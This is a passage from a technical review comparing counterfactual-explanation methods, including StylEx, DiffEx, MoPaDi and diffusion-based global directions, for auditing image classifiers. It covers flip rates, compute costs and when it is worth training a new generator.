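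A direction that flips nearly every decision may not correspond to a single cue. The main direction for age changed a woman's skin and mouth but mostly changed men's upper lips, possibly because older men in the photographs more often had mustaches. The directions found from five different starting photographs had almost the same flip rate (96.4% ± 0.8) but changed the faces in different ways. An auditor who used only one starting photograph would see only some of the cues.

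*DiffEx* reports that this method found no explanation on microscope images. The failure may come from training without the classifier, but the two methods also find their directions differently, and *DiffEx* attributes the failure to the use of a single image. Running DiffEx without its classifier loss would help show whether the classifier made the difference, but the paper includes no such test.

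### Explaining a classifier built on the generator's own code

In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) train the generator before the classifier. Their system, MoPaDi, trains a diffusion autoencoder on microscope images of tissue, then trains the classifier on the encoder's 512 features. The classifier receives only these features, so it can't use a cue that the encoder has dropped. For the same reason, MoPaDi can't audit a finished classifier that works directly on images.

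MoPaDi moves an image's code along the classifier's weights if the classifier is linear, and follows the gradient for each image if it is more complex. It has no ranked list of directions. At the stronger settings, about 97% to 100% of the edited images for breast, lung and liver cancer received the opposite label. Four expert readers mistook 41.7% of the synthetic images for real ones.

The edits often changed the color of the tissue stain as well as the cells. To separate the two effects, Žigutytė and colleagues transferred the stain color between the original and edited images and reran the classifier. For a genetic defect found in some bowel tumors, the edits raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Tissue structure contributed 7.4 and stain 1.1. An auditor could do the same with any generator's edit that changes two cues at once, as long as the auditor can name both cues and swap one of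 them with software.

### How the costs compare

| Method | Training for a new classifier | Work per edited image | Access to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StylEx | New generator, about a week on eight processors | One generator pass | Gradients for training, outputs for ranking | Ranked coordinates |
| DiME | None | About 1,800 passes per attempt | Gradients | One edit per image |
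| Retinal method (Ilanchezian and colleagues) | Robust helper classifier | 1.14 minutes | Gradients | One edit per image |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Small proxy network | About 32,000 passes with all 128 step lengths | Outputs | Ranked directions |
| DiffEx | New diffusion autoencoder | Full removal of noise | Gradients for training, outputs for ranking | Ranked directions |
| MoPaDi | Classifier must use the encoder's features | Full removal of noise | Classifier's weights or gradients | One direction per class or per image |

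Diffusion still takes a lot of compute when directions can be reused. Sobieski and Biecek use 250 passes to generate each image, so trying 128 step lengths takes 32,000 passes. Training the proxy requires about 8,000 generated images, which adds another two million. At 250 passes per image, AttFind's 11.5 million edits would take 2.9 billion passes. That is a good reason for DiffEx to test ten directions rather than thousands.

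However, Sobieski and Biecek's method is the only one in the table that requires just the classifier's scores. An auditor could use it on a commercial product that provides scores but no gradients.

### Few direct comparisons

No 2026 study appears to test StylEx or progressive exaggeration against a diffusion method on the same classifier. The closest is by Kelly and colleagues, who compared their own method with MoPaDi and GANterfactual, a GAN that translates images from one class to another. They plot the success rates of the other two methods but don't give the numbers.

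Their distance results are unfavorable to the GAN. On brain scans, every GAN edit differed more from its original, pixel by pixel, than 99% of pairs of different scans differed from each other. The GAN's edits were also less varied than the originals on both brain scans and skin lesions. The diffusion edits were less varied than the originals on skin lesions but more varied on brain scans. The researchers ran both systems with default settings, so better tuning might change the result.

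Sobieski and Biecek made a more controlled comparison by applying the same search to a diffusion autoencoder and to StyleGAN-XL, a larger relative of StyleGAN2. The main direction flipped 96% of age decisions and 97.5% of smile decisions with the diffusion model, compared with 76% and 92% with the GAN. The FID for age was 9.5 with the diffusion model and 27.2 with the GAN. Using the same search settings for both may have favored the diffusion model, since they designed the method for it. Neither generator was trained with the classifier, so the results support diffusion as a type of generator but don't show what classifier training would add.

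### When to train a new generator

Training with the classifier is most worthwhile for subtle cues in specialized images. Without this training, StylEx's retina generator drew only healthy eyes. Ilanchezian and colleagues got a fixed model to draw lesions by adding images of diseased eyes, but an auditor can't add examples of a shortcut that nobody has identified. Classifier training isn't always necessary, however. A fixed model flipped 75% to 91% of the decisions about chest X-rays.

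Before training a new diffusion autoencoder, an auditor can test a fixed one. The auditor rebuilds a few hundred images from their content codes, with random noise in place of their own noise codes, and compares the classifier's logits with those for the originals. If the logits change a lot, the content code has probably lost something that the classifier uses, and training with the classifier is worthwhile. If they hardly change, the fixed model is a reasonable place to start, although a rebuilt image can sometimes produce the same logit through a different cue.

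Large models for one kind of image may further reduce the need to train a generator for each classifier. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* (Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, 2024) trained a diffusion model called DiffChest on 515,704 chest X-rays from 194,956 patients. Readers agreed closely (Fleiss' κ of at least 0.8) on the treatment-related confounders it revealed.

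For everyday photographs, a new generator is rarely worth training. Training StylEx's generator on the classifier's signal raised its flip rates on faces by less than one percentage point, so an auditor who wants ranked coordinates can run AttFind on an existing StyleGAN2. For other subjects, Zeid and Bender edit pictures of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with a general image generator, without retraining it. However, they have to train a smoothed copy of each classifier to get stable gradients.

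The generator still has to suit the photographs it edits. Sobieski and Biecek used a model trained only on celebrity faces to edit pictures of other things, and the classifier labeled 88% of the edited banjos "acoustic guitar". They regard this as a success, but a model trained on few, if any, images of guitars is unlikely to draw the features that distinguish them from banjos. The classifier may have responded to distortions instead.

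If developers retrain a classifier every month, StylEx would need 12 new generators a year, which would take about 16,000 processor-hours to train. Editing 500 photographs for each version with the retinal method would take about 114 hours a year, plus the time to train any new helper classifiers. A fixed generator also makes the versions easier to compare, because if this month's edits add ink and last month's did not, retraining the generator can't be the cause.

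A team that already has a StylEx generator could keep it and rerun only AttFind on each new version of the classifier. This would show how the effects of the known coordinates change, but it could miss a cue that only the new version uses. To check for this, the team could rebuild recent photographs with the generator and compare the new classifier's logits on the originals and the rebuilt versions. It could then train another generator only when the logits no longer match.
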